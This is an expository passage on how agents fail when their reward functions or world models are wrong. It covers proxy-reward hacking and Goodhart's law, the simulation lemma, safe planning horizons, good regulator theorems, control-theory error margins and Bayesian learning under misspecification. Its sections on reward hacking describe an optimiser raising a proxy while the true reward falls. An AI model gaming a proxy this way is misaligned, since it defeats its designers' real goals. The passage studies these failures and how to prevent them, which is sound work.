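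The reverse does not hold, because a wrong reward function can produce failures that a wrong transition model cannot. Suppose a designer wants an agent to press the right-hand of two buttons, but the reward function rewards pressing the left-hand one in every state, and nothing that happens after the press affects the reward. An agent with the correct reward function would press the right-hand button even if its transition model were completely wrong.

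Rewards and models also differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies, as it does if it cannot randomise. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward function then has a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies with different values become tied, and stops before their order flips. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem needs one more condition, though they consider the omission minor. The condition rules out cases such as a list of only two policies. If one of the two is better, any proxy that prefers either of them must match the true ranking or reverse it.

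No such guarantee exists for models, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample that fits the reservoir. Suppose the manager earns a point each week for releasing water when the reservoir is high or holding it when the reservoir is low, and that the reservoir is equally likely to start high or low. He can follow this rule, do the opposite, or always release. The first policy earns a point every week and the second never does. The third earns a point only in the weeks when the reservoir is high, so it always ranks between the other two. The manager will therefore rank the three policies correctly, however badly he predicts how the water level will change.

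The guarantee fails here because every model is equivalent to the real one, so the counterexample is not evidence that finite lists make wrong models dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee that a safe model exists that is not equivalent to the real one. The theorem about rewards guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer still has to find it.

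### How errors build up over a long plan

A reversal may be too small to matter. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a wrong model can misjudge the value of a policy. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If δ is 0.01, the model misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability at each step. Write h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), which is also the highest value that any policy can have. If the reward function is correct, the lemma says that

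error in value ≤ δ × h × (h − 1).

The error grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more steps at which events can depart from the prediction, and each departure can spoil more of the steps that follow. With about h steps, a chance δ of departing at each, and a loss of up to about h points each time, the total comes to about δh².

For long horizons the original lemma is far too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the predicted and true probabilities instead. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so when δ is 0.01, at least 90 per cent is left after ten steps and 37 per cent after a hundred. Their version of the lemma is

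error in value ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With δ at 0.01 the two limits are as follows.

| Effective horizon (and highest possible value) | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches the new limit, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. An agent that plans with the wrong model may underrate the best policy by as much as this limit and overrate the policy it chooses by the same amount, so it loses at most twice the limit compared with the best policy.

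### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues used this limit to work out how far ahead an agent can plan before serious reversals become possible. They call a model ε-exploitable if there are two policies where the real world favours one by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. This cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

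Suppose the tolerance ε is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in a single step. If δ is 0.01, the square root is √400, or 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. If δ is 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. The model has to be a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about nine times as far ahead. As a rough guide, the safe horizon is a little more than √(ε/δ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

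A simple case shows that the formula is exact. An agent earns one point a day for as long as a dam stands. Using the left-hand sluice is harmless, but each day of using the right-hand one carries a 1 per cent chance of permanently wrecking the dam. The agent's model swaps the two sluices. With an effective horizon of 11, always using the left-hand sluice is worth 11 points and always using the right-hand one is worth 10. The model reverses these values, so it undervalues the left-hand policy by exactly one point and overvalues the right-hand policy by the same amount. With a horizon of 101 and the same model, the agent would choose a policy worth 50.5 points over one worth 101.

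The formula rules out cases where the model and the real world rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a clear margin. The model could still rank the worse policy slightly higher when the real difference is larger than ε, so the agent's loss can exceed the tolerance. Lobel and Parr's result limits the loss to 2ε, which means an agent at the safe horizon of 11 steps could lose at most two points by trusting its model.

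Shortening the horizon can make a planner ignore outcomes that matter. A manager who looks only 11 weeks ahead may rank his plans reliably for those weeks but ignore next year's drought. He has reduced the effect of errors in his model by adopting a goal he does not really hold. Jiang and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2015. As *POMRL* (2022) restates their result, the horizon that minimises loss on the original goal gets longer as the agent collects more data for its model. In the simulated control tasks of *HaM-World* (2026), looking 20 steps ahead instead of six lowered a planner's return on three tasks out of four.

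The safe horizon is also a worst-case figure, and δ is a crude measure of error. It doesn't depend on how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a depth table puts all of its probability on 49 units when the reservoir holds 48, δ is 1, just as it would be if the table put it all on 60. δ also doesn't depend on whether an error affects the agent's choices.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared small models with three states and an effective horizon of 10, using policies that differed only in the probability of taking the first of two actions. One model had a δ of 0.81 but reversed no pair by more than 0.66 points each way, whereas another had a smaller δ of 0.64 and reversed a pair by 4.35. The formula allowed for reversals of more than 8 points in both cases. A third model, made by blending the true probabilities with uniform ones, had a δ of 0.14 and reversed nothing. *The Evaluation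 Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on one task. The version with the worst one-step predictions was the best at long-range planning.

### How often optimisation does harm

The theorems prove that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimiser will ever come across it. In the example with the two sluice settings, the manager could make the reversal as small as he liked by taking a smaller step. A planner might also never consider either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, even though its owner would prefer that. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also expect small, rare reversals to pose little danger in practice.

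Both groups also assume a finite number of states and actions. Water levels and sluice openings vary continuously, so the theorems apply to the reservoir only if the manager rounds these levels and openings to a finite set of values. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous worlds, and worlds the agent can only partly observe, to later work.

For wrong rewards, there is at least an estimate of how often harm occurs. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) simulated small, finite worlds such as grids, branching trees and sets of states with random transitions. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced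 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies the researchers chose to sample, so it is not an estimate for systems in use. Most of the falls were small, and they tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. They also tended to be smaller for agents that gave less weight to later rewards, but this correlation was only 0.07. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give no comparable count for wrong models.

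Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts of each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and an agent that optimises it tries to move as far as possible in that direction. Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward are 53 degrees apart. Inside the solid, each unit of movement along the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy and 0.6 to the true reward. When the agent reaches a face, it can increase the proxy further only by sliding along that face. On some faces, each unit of sliding would add 0.28 to the proxy and subtract 0.6 from the true reward. As the agent continues, it gains less of the proxy per unit of movement, and its movement is more likely to reduce the true reward.

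The proposed remedy is to stop optimising early. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the designer estimates the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops once a unit of movement adds less to the proxy than the sine of that angle. For 53 degrees the sine is 0.8, so the agent would stop at the face where a unit of movement adds only 0.28. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward.

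The stopping rule also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It has to be safe for every reward function within the angle that could be the true one, so it often stops an agent that could safely have continued. For example, it would stop the agent at a face where each unit of sliding adds 0.6 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. If the designer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

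The rule also assumes that the transition probabilities are known. They determine the shape of the solid, so an agent with a wrong model would be wrong about where the faces it moves along are, even if its reward function were perfect.

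## Theory: how accurate a model must be for reliable control

The safe horizon in the last section applies to an agent that relies on its model throughout a plan. A household thermostat keeps a room comfortable for years without doing this. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and nothing in the device represents the size of the room or how much heat the walls lose.

Some theorists have tried to prove that every successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. Others think an agent can do without one as long as it keeps observing the world. Both views have good cases to support them, which differ mainly in how many goals the agent has to serve and how fast its mistakes grow between observations.

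### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that anyone who wants to control a complex system has to make a model of it. The regulator responds to the system's state with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. They call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. If a sluice keeper holds a river at its usual level on 70 per cent of days and lets it rise on the other 30 per cent, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If he improves the split to 80 and 20, it falls to 0.72.

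If a regulator has the lowest possible entropy, all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could take the action with the more common outcome slightly more often, and the entropy would fall, as it did for the keeper. That is impossible because the entropy is already at its lowest. The regulator can therefore keep one action in each state and drop the rest, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed action for each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model because its actions mirror the states of the system.

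Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves far less than their paper's title implies. Modelling usually means working out a system's variables or structure from partial information, but the proof assumes that the regulator already sees the state perfectly. A device that merely copied the state as its action would therefore count as a model. Wentworth grants that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it first worked out the state and then chose an action, but this does not mean that it does so internally. Conant and Ashby themselves allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered those unnecessarily complex.

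Their measure of success, low entropy of outcomes, is also odd. A keeper who floods the valley every day achieves zero entropy, because the outcome is always predictable. Wentworth avoids this problem by using high expected utility instead, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that are partly random.

*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model also fits systems that do not use one. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes the different claim that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model. An observer could therefore describe a thermostat as having a model even if its wiring contains none.

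Wentworth also proved a stronger theorem, under extra conditions. Suppose the keeper reads the river gauges in the morning and wants to leave the evening shift as short a note as possible. If the evening job is always to prevent a flood, the note need only give a setting for the sluice. But if the shift learns only in the evening whether to prevent a flood, fill the irrigation channels or keep a ford passable, the note has to serve all three jobs. Wentworth showed that if the possible jobs are varied enough, the shortest note that still allows the best decision has to record the exact probability of each state of the river, given the morning's readings. The jobs are varied enough if, whenever two sets of readings support different beliefs about the river, at least one job calls for different actions.

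This argument does support having a model, but it covers only agents that decide optimally and store as little as they can. It also concerns what an agent believes about the river's present state, while planning requires beliefs about how the river will respond to the sluice.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dismiss the good regulator theorem partly because a regulator that takes the same action in every state can pass the theorem's test. Their own theorem assumes a competent agent that sees the current state in full, in a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent in the sense that it has a failure rate f, so its chance of achieving any goal of this kind is at least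 1 − f times the best possible chance.

A researcher can work out the probabilities of the world from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose a rusty sluice opens with probability 0.3 each time someone tries it. The agent must try it 100 times, and its goal is to bet correctly on whether the sluice will open more than r times or at most r times. Its first action commits it to one of the two bets. A competent agent bets on more than 10 if r is 10, and on at most 60 if r is 60. As the researcher raises r, the best possible agent switches bets when r reaches 30, which gives an estimate of 30/100, or 0.3. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

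If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate that the researcher recovers, Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))].

If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent (f = 0.5) on goals with 101 sub-goals, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. For goals with 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.01. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore have an accurate model encoded in its policy if it maintains that rate over very long sequences.

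The theorem also means that an agent must fall below the standard on at least one of the goals if its choices imply a probability further from the truth than this limit. Observing the world cannot prevent this, because the agent has to commit before it has seen how the sluice behaves.

The requirement does not apply to purely myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. For example, a myopic agent choosing between two sluices to lower the water at once needs to know only which is more likely to work. It would choose the left one whether the chances of success were 0.9 for the left and 0.8 for the right, or 0.2 and 0.1.

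The theorem guarantees little about rare transitions as well. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the same half-reliable agent and 101 sub-goals, the limit on the error is 0.0063, about six times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true probability, the agent would have to meet the same standard on goals with about 400,000 sub-goals. This gap matters because many of the constraints that ruin plans are rare events. The theorem also assumes that the agent can eventually get from every state to every other, so it doesn't cover permanent damage, such as the wrecked dam in the last section.

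A small experiment suggests that the result does not depend on agents meeting the theorem's exact standard of competence. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The team still recovered the transition probabilities from the agents with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

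The researchers recover information contained in the policy. They do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. Their proof also requires the agent to see the whole state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the proof to agents that see only part of the state, provided that the world can be reset so that someone can query the agent repeatedly from the same starting point.

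An agent needs still more knowledge to cope with changes to its surroundings. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs well under a large set of such changes. The later paper explains why the extra knowledge is needed. Suppose two gauges always move together. An agent can pursue any goal in the present world without knowing which gauge drives the other, but it needs to know this once somebody disconnects one of them.

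### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model". Richens and colleagues describe his view as being that intelligent behaviour can emerge from constant cycles of perceiving and acting, without the agent learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. They concede that later work has largely supported him, because developers have built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without explicit models. But they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn models implicitly.

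The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Brooks denied that a designer has to give an agent a model or make it learn one as a separate part. The theorem allows this, but it implies that a general agent must still acquire the same information, so leaving out the separate model does not avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works.

A more radical challenge comes from the psychology of perception. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash argue that natural selection favours perceptions tuned to fitness over perceptions tuned to truth. They compare what we see to the icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon is useful even though the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular, and in their view the lion that someone sees is the same sort of symbol. *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) restates the claim against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who saw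 nothing in biology to suggest that cognition has any proper function other than forming true beliefs. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) ask whether the orders and geometries in our experience also exist in the world when nobody observes them.

Suppose an animal drinks from pools that hold one, two, three or four units of water. It scores 10 points for drinking from a pool with two or three units. It scores nothing for a pool with one unit, which leaves it thirsty, or four, which may drown it. The animal can see only two colours. If one colour marks the pools with one or two units and the other marks those with three or four, the colours track the amount of water but don't help the animal choose, since either gives 5 points on average. If one colour instead marks the pools with two or three units and the other marks the rest, the animal can always choose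 the first colour and score 10. It will then leave more offspring, even though it can't tell which pools hold more water.

*Objects of consciousness* includes a critic's objection that truth works in the service of fitness when a tiger is charging at you. This objection has force in the example of the pools. The second animal's colours accurately indicate which pools are good to drink from, which is what matters to it. They leave out the amount of water, but this does the animal no harm as long as it only drinks.

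Now suppose the animal sometimes needs a deep pool to hide in and sometimes a shallow one to wade across, each worth 10 points. The animal that sees drinkability gets 10 points for drinking but only 5 each for hiding and wading, an average of 6.7. The animal that sees depth gets 5 for drinking and 10 each for hiding and wading, an average of 8.3. An animal that could see all four amounts would get 10 every time.

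Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, make this reply using their own evolutionary simulations. The argument requires both flexible goals and inflexible perception. If the animal's eyes could recolour the pools for every new goal, it would never need to see how much water they held. If its perception stays fixed while its goals change, it has to perceive something that serves all of those goals, and the actual amount of water does.

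Wentworth's evening shift needs a full description of the river for much the same reason that the agent in Richens and colleagues' paper needs accurate probabilities. An agent with one unchanging task can get by with a rule that happens to work, but an agent whose tasks vary needs an accurate account of the conditions those tasks share.

### Correcting each step

None of this shows how accurate a model must be if the agent has one and also watches the results. Take a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. If the tank is slightly too hot, the reaction speeds up and heats it further, and if it is slightly too cool, the reaction slows and the tank cools further. Suppose any deviation from the target temperature grows by a factor of 1.2 each minute, but the agent controlling the heater and cooler believes the factor is 1.1.

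An agent that predicts ten minutes ahead without measuring expects a deviation of one degree to grow to 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59 degrees, but it grows to 1.2¹⁰, or 6.19 degrees. An agent with the same wrong model can do much better if it measures the temperature each minute. When it measures a deviation of one degree, it expects 1.1 degrees a minute later and removes 1.1. The deviation would have grown to 1.2 degrees, so 0.1 of a degree remains. The next correction leaves 0.01, and the one after that 0.001.

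The agent doesn't have to measure every minute. Suppose it makes one correction after each measurement and then waits, since its model predicts no further deviation. The remaining tenth of a degree grows by a factor of 1.2 each minute until the next measurement. If the agent measures every 13 minutes, a deviation of one degree shrinks to 0.89 by the next measurement. If it measures every 14 minutes, the deviation grows to 1.07, and the agent slowly loses control. A planner that acts on feedback therefore needs a model that is accurate enough over the time between measurements, which may be far shorter than the plan.

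### Misjudging the effect of an action

Feedback is less forgiving of a mistake about what the agent's own actions do. Let the agent now know the growth factor, a, but misjudge its heater and cooler. Write m for the true effect of a correction divided by the effect that the agent believes it has. The agent sees a deviation x, expects it to become ax, and applies a correction that it believes will remove ax. The correction really removes max, so

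next deviation = a(1 − m)x.

The deviation shrinks only if a(1 − m) lies between −1 and 1, so m must lie between 1 − 1/a and 1 + 1/a. At a growth factor of 1.2, the agent stays in control if the true effect is between 0.17 and 1.83 times the believed one. At a growth factor of 3, the range is only 0.67 to 1.33. The table shows what a one-degree deviation becomes after one correction.

| True effect ÷ believed effect | Growth factor 1.2 | Growth factor 3 |
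|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −3 |

If the cooler is too weak, the deviation grows faster than the corrections can reduce it, and if it is too strong, each correction overshoots and the tank swings between too hot and too cold by a larger amount each time. If the agent has the direction wrong and heats the tank when it means to cool it, every correction adds to the deviation that prompted it, even with perfect observation.

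Systems that settle by themselves tolerate much larger errors. If deviations shrink to 0.8 of their size each minute when left alone, m can be between −0.25 and 2.25, so a weak push in the wrong direction does no lasting harm. The reservoir is between the two cases. An error in its water level neither grows nor shrinks by itself, so m can be between 0 and 2. If the old depth table overstates the volume by the same proportion at every depth, each unit released lowers the water 1.25 times as far as the manager expects. His weekly corrections will still bring the level to his target, but they cannot supply the 12 units of water that never existed.

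An agent that doubts its model can correct more cautiously. Suppose the growth factor is 3 and the agent removes what it believes to be 2.5 times the deviation instead of 3 times. It now stays in control if the true effect is between 0.8 and 1.6 times the believed one, so it can cope with a cooler 1.5 times as strong as it believed. But it is less protected against a weak cooler, and if its model was right, half of each deviation remains after every correction. With a growth factor of 3, any rule that corrects in fixed proportion to the deviation fails if the largest effect it has to allow for is more than twice the smallest. With a growth factor of 1.2, the largest can be up to 11 times the smallest.

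### When small errors cost little

Staying in control is the least that an agent wants, and it may still pay for its errors through poorer performance. Suppose a random disturbance hits the tank each minute, and measure cost by the average squared deviation from the target. Let the agent misjudge only the growth factor again, by an amount e. Each new deviation is then e times the last one plus a fresh disturbance. If V is the average squared deviation in the long run and the disturbances have a variance of 1,

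V = e²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − e²).

An agent with the correct growth factor has a V of 1. An error of 0.1 raises V by 1 per cent and an error of 0.2 raises it by about 4 per cent, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the increase. An error of 0.5 raises V by 33 per cent, and an error of 0.9 raises it by 426 per cent. At an error of 1, the agent loses control and V grows without limit.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the same pattern holds much more generally. They studied systems with any number of variables that respond in proportion to their present state and to the agent's actions, with a cost that depends on the squares of both. Certainty equivalence is the practice of fitting a model to data and then acting as if it were exactly true. If the model's error is small enough, the extra cost of doing this is at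 most proportional to the square of that error.

The square arises because cost is flat around its minimum. A slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong policy, and a small departure from the best policy hardly changes the cost. The error in a fitted model usually falls as 1/√N for N observations, so the extra cost falls as 1/N. With a hundred times as much data, an agent's model is about ten times as accurate, and the guaranteed limit on its extra cost is about a hundred times lower.

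Earlier researchers had proved that a more cautious controller, designed to withstand model errors, loses performance at most in proportion to the error. That controller remains safe under considerably larger errors than a certainty-equivalent one. Mania and colleagues conclude that certainty equivalence is better when the model is already very good, and that caution matters under moderate uncertainty. An agent that cannot tell which situation it is in has reason to be cautious first, because caution at worst reduces its performance somewhat, whereas a certainty-equivalent agent may lose control altogether if its model error is too large.

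"Small enough" is a demanding condition in this theorem. The limit on extra cost grows with the fifteenth power of a number, which is one plus the largest of several measures of the system, including how strongly it responds and how strongly the best controller acts. Doubling that number from 2 to 4, with all else equal, multiplies the limit by 32,768. Mania and colleagues say they could have tightened the formula by making it longer, so the high power reflects the proof as well as the difficulty of control.

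No single error threshold is safe for every system. In an example from the same paper, an action has a small effect ε on a quantity that otherwise stays constant, but in the agent's model the action has no effect. The model's error is only ε, which can be arbitrarily small, yet the agent cannot use the model to control the quantity because it believes that none of its actions will change it.

### A controller with almost no margin

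In 1978 the American engineer John Doyle showed how bad this could get for a controller that was optimal according to its model. His result is surprising because an optimal controller that measures the whole state exactly and corrects continuously can tolerate large errors in the strength of its actions. For systems of the kind that Mania and colleagues studied, such a controller stays stable as long as its actions are more than half as strong as its model predicts, with no upper limit.

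Doyle considered a controller that receives only noisy readings of part of the state. The standard method is to estimate the full state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from the model and adjusts its estimate when the actual reading differs. The controller then acts on the estimate as if it were the true state. This method is the best possible if the model is exactly right.

Doyle's example has two linked quantities that both grow if left alone, and the controller receives a noisy reading of only one of them. The optimal design has two settings: the control gain, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to its estimate, and the filter gain, which determines how far it adjusts that estimate when a reading differs from its prediction. The best control gain depends only on how large the penalty on deviations is compared with the penalty on actions. The best filter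 gain depends only on how large the disturbances are compared with the noise in the readings. Doyle's formulas give the following margins.

| Both gains | The controller fails if its actions are stronger than believed by more than |
|---|---|
| 4.24 | 5.6 per cent |
| 10 | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 0.01 per cent |

The margin shrinks because the two gains multiply each other. If an action has slightly more effect than the model predicts, the next reading differs from the filter's prediction. The filter treats the difference as a disturbance and adjusts its estimate sharply. The controller then reacts forcefully to a disturbance that never happened, and this action also has more effect than predicted. In Doyle's stability formula, the error in the modeled effect is multiplied by the product of the gains, which is 10,000 in the last row of the table.

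A designer who expects larger disturbances will therefore choose a higher filter gain, and one who puts a small penalty on strong actions will choose a higher control gain. Doyle noted that engineers had often adjusted their designs in these ways to make controllers less sensitive to error. He added that the problem also occurs in systems that are stable without control, and concluded that designers have to test the margin of each design separately. As a partial remedy, he suggested designing the filter as if the system had extra noise. The filter is then no longer optimal for the original model, but the controller may tolerate more error.

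Doyle's result is compatible with the later theorem, although small errors are disastrous in the first and do little harm in the second. Mania and colleagues discuss this apparent conflict because their theorem also covers controllers with partial and noisy readings. They proved that each system has some margin of error within which the loss of performance is quadratic in the error, while Doyle proved that no single margin, however small, is enough for all systems. Both results hold because the margin differs between systems and can be arbitrarily small. In the tank, the agent can misjudge the effect of its actions by up to 1/a of the believed effect in either direction. This margin is positive for every growth factor a, but it shrinks towards zero as a increases.

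An agent can't reliably calculate from its own model whether that model is good enough, because the margin for error depends on the true system. Suppose deviations in the tank grow by a factor of 3 each minute, but the agent believes the factor is 1.2. It calculates that it can misjudge the effect of its corrections by 83 per cent and stay in control. Yet it loses control even if it judges that effect perfectly. When the deviation is 1 degree and about to reach 3, the agent removes only 1.2 degrees, so after one minute it finds a deviation of 1.8 degrees where it expected none. From that reading alone it can learn that its growth factor is wrong, provided that it uses the reading to revise its model as well as to choose its next correction.

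## Theory: why experience may not correct a wrong model

One objection to these examples is that a wrong model shouldn't last. The agent in charge of the overheating tank finds a deviation it did not expect, and the reservoir manager runs short of water, so both have evidence that something is wrong. A theorem supports this objection by showing that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will come to believe the truth if it gave the truth some probability at the start and sees enough informative data.

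Either condition can fail. The agent may never have considered the truth, or its own choices may prevent it from seeing the informative data. When both happen, a false belief can agree with everything the agent observes.

### When every hypothesis is false

A sluice jams on 30 per cent of days. Its keeper considers only two hypotheses, that it jams on 5 per cent of days or that it jams on 60 per cent. He starts by giving them even odds and updates his beliefs every day. His model is misspecified, meaning that his set of hypotheses does not contain the truth.

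Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where such a learner ends up. Under certain conditions, his beliefs become confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q(y) is the true probability of an outcome y, and p(y) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)],

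summed over all outcomes. It is zero only if the hypothesis is exactly right, and otherwise it measures how much support the hypothesis loses to the truth with each observation, on average.

For the keeper, D is 0.32 for the first story and 0.18 for the second. The gap of 0.14 accumulates each day, and after 50 days the odds are typically about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the second story. He is then almost certain that the sluice jams twice as often as it does. The first story is closer in percentage points, but KL divergence heavily penalises a story that treats common events as rare.

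In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for much richer sets of hypotheses, such as all curves of a certain kind. A learner with a large set of hypotheses that excludes the truth still ends up near the best fit in the set.

Berk showed with an example that beliefs may also never settle. Suppose that the sluice jams on half of all days, but the keeper considers only two hypotheses, that it jams on 25 per cent of days or on 75 per cent. Each day with a jam triples the odds in favour of 75 per cent, and each day without one divides them by three. Whenever days with a jam outnumber days without by five, the odds are 243 to 1 in favour of 75 per cent. Sooner or later, days without a jam will be ahead by five, and the odds will be 243 to 1 in favour of 25 per cent. The keeper will keep swinging between near-certainty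 in one wrong figure and near-certainty in the other.

### Beliefs about what nobody tries

The keeper sees the evidence whatever he does, but many agents see only the results of the actions they choose. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player does what is best given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently.

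For example, villagers may water their fields only at night because they believe the mill owner would close the channel if they watered by day. He wouldn't mind, but they never find out because they never try it. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) traces the Lucas critique to false beliefs of this kind.

People can end up in this position for sound reasons. A farmer grows wheat worth 5 a season. She thinks a new crop has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 8 and a 90 per cent chance of being worth 2, and she could find out which by growing it for one season. The trial would bring in 2.6 on average, which is 2.4 less than wheat. If the crop turns out to be worth 8, she gains 3 in every later season. With each season discounted by a factor of 0.8, those gains add up to 12, or 1.2 when multiplied by the 10 per cent chance of getting them. This is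 less than the 2.4 the trial would cost, so she keeps growing wheat and never learns that the new crop is in fact worth 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gain would be 2.7, and she would run the trial.

A farmer who makes the opposite mistake, wrongly thinking the new crop is worth 8, will plant it and discover the error from the harvest. Ba (2021) makes this point about investors in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and remain pessimistic, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

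### When the best fit recommends the wrong action

The farmer's hypotheses include the truth, so she lacks only data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents whose hypotheses leave the truth out and whose actions also affect the data. A policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- The policy is the best one given the agent's beliefs.
- The agent believes only the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, for the data that this policy produces.

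They proved that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. If the agent's hypotheses include the truth, the definition reduces to a self-confirming equilibrium. If the data also single out one hypothesis, it reduces to the ordinary equilibrium of game theory, in which beliefs are correct.

One of their examples goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the comment has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of his comment and some noise. He doesn't know about regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

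Suppose he begins by criticising everyone below average and praising everyone else. The students he criticises score −0.8 on average the first time and 0 the second, so he concludes that criticism improves a performance by 0.8. The students he praises go from 0.8 to 0, so he concludes that praise worsens a performance by 0.8. He therefore starts to criticise some good performances too. This harms his reputation, and the harm increases with the quality of the performance. If the harm is 1.81 for each standard deviation above average, he ends up criticising everyone below one standard deviation above average, which is 84 per cent of his students. He then estimates from his data that criticism adds 0.29 and praise takes away 1.53. The difference of 1.81 (the rounded figures add to 1.82) equals the harm from criticising the best student on his list, so he has no reason to change his policy again.

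The instructor keeps trying both comments forever and still doesn't learn that his model is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo stress that persistent experimentation does not guarantee correct beliefs when the model is misspecified. His records refute his model. If it were right, the better performers among the students he criticised would also do better the second time, and they don't. But when he updates by Bayes' rule, he only adjusts his estimates of the two comments' effects and never questions his assumption that a first performance predicts the second.

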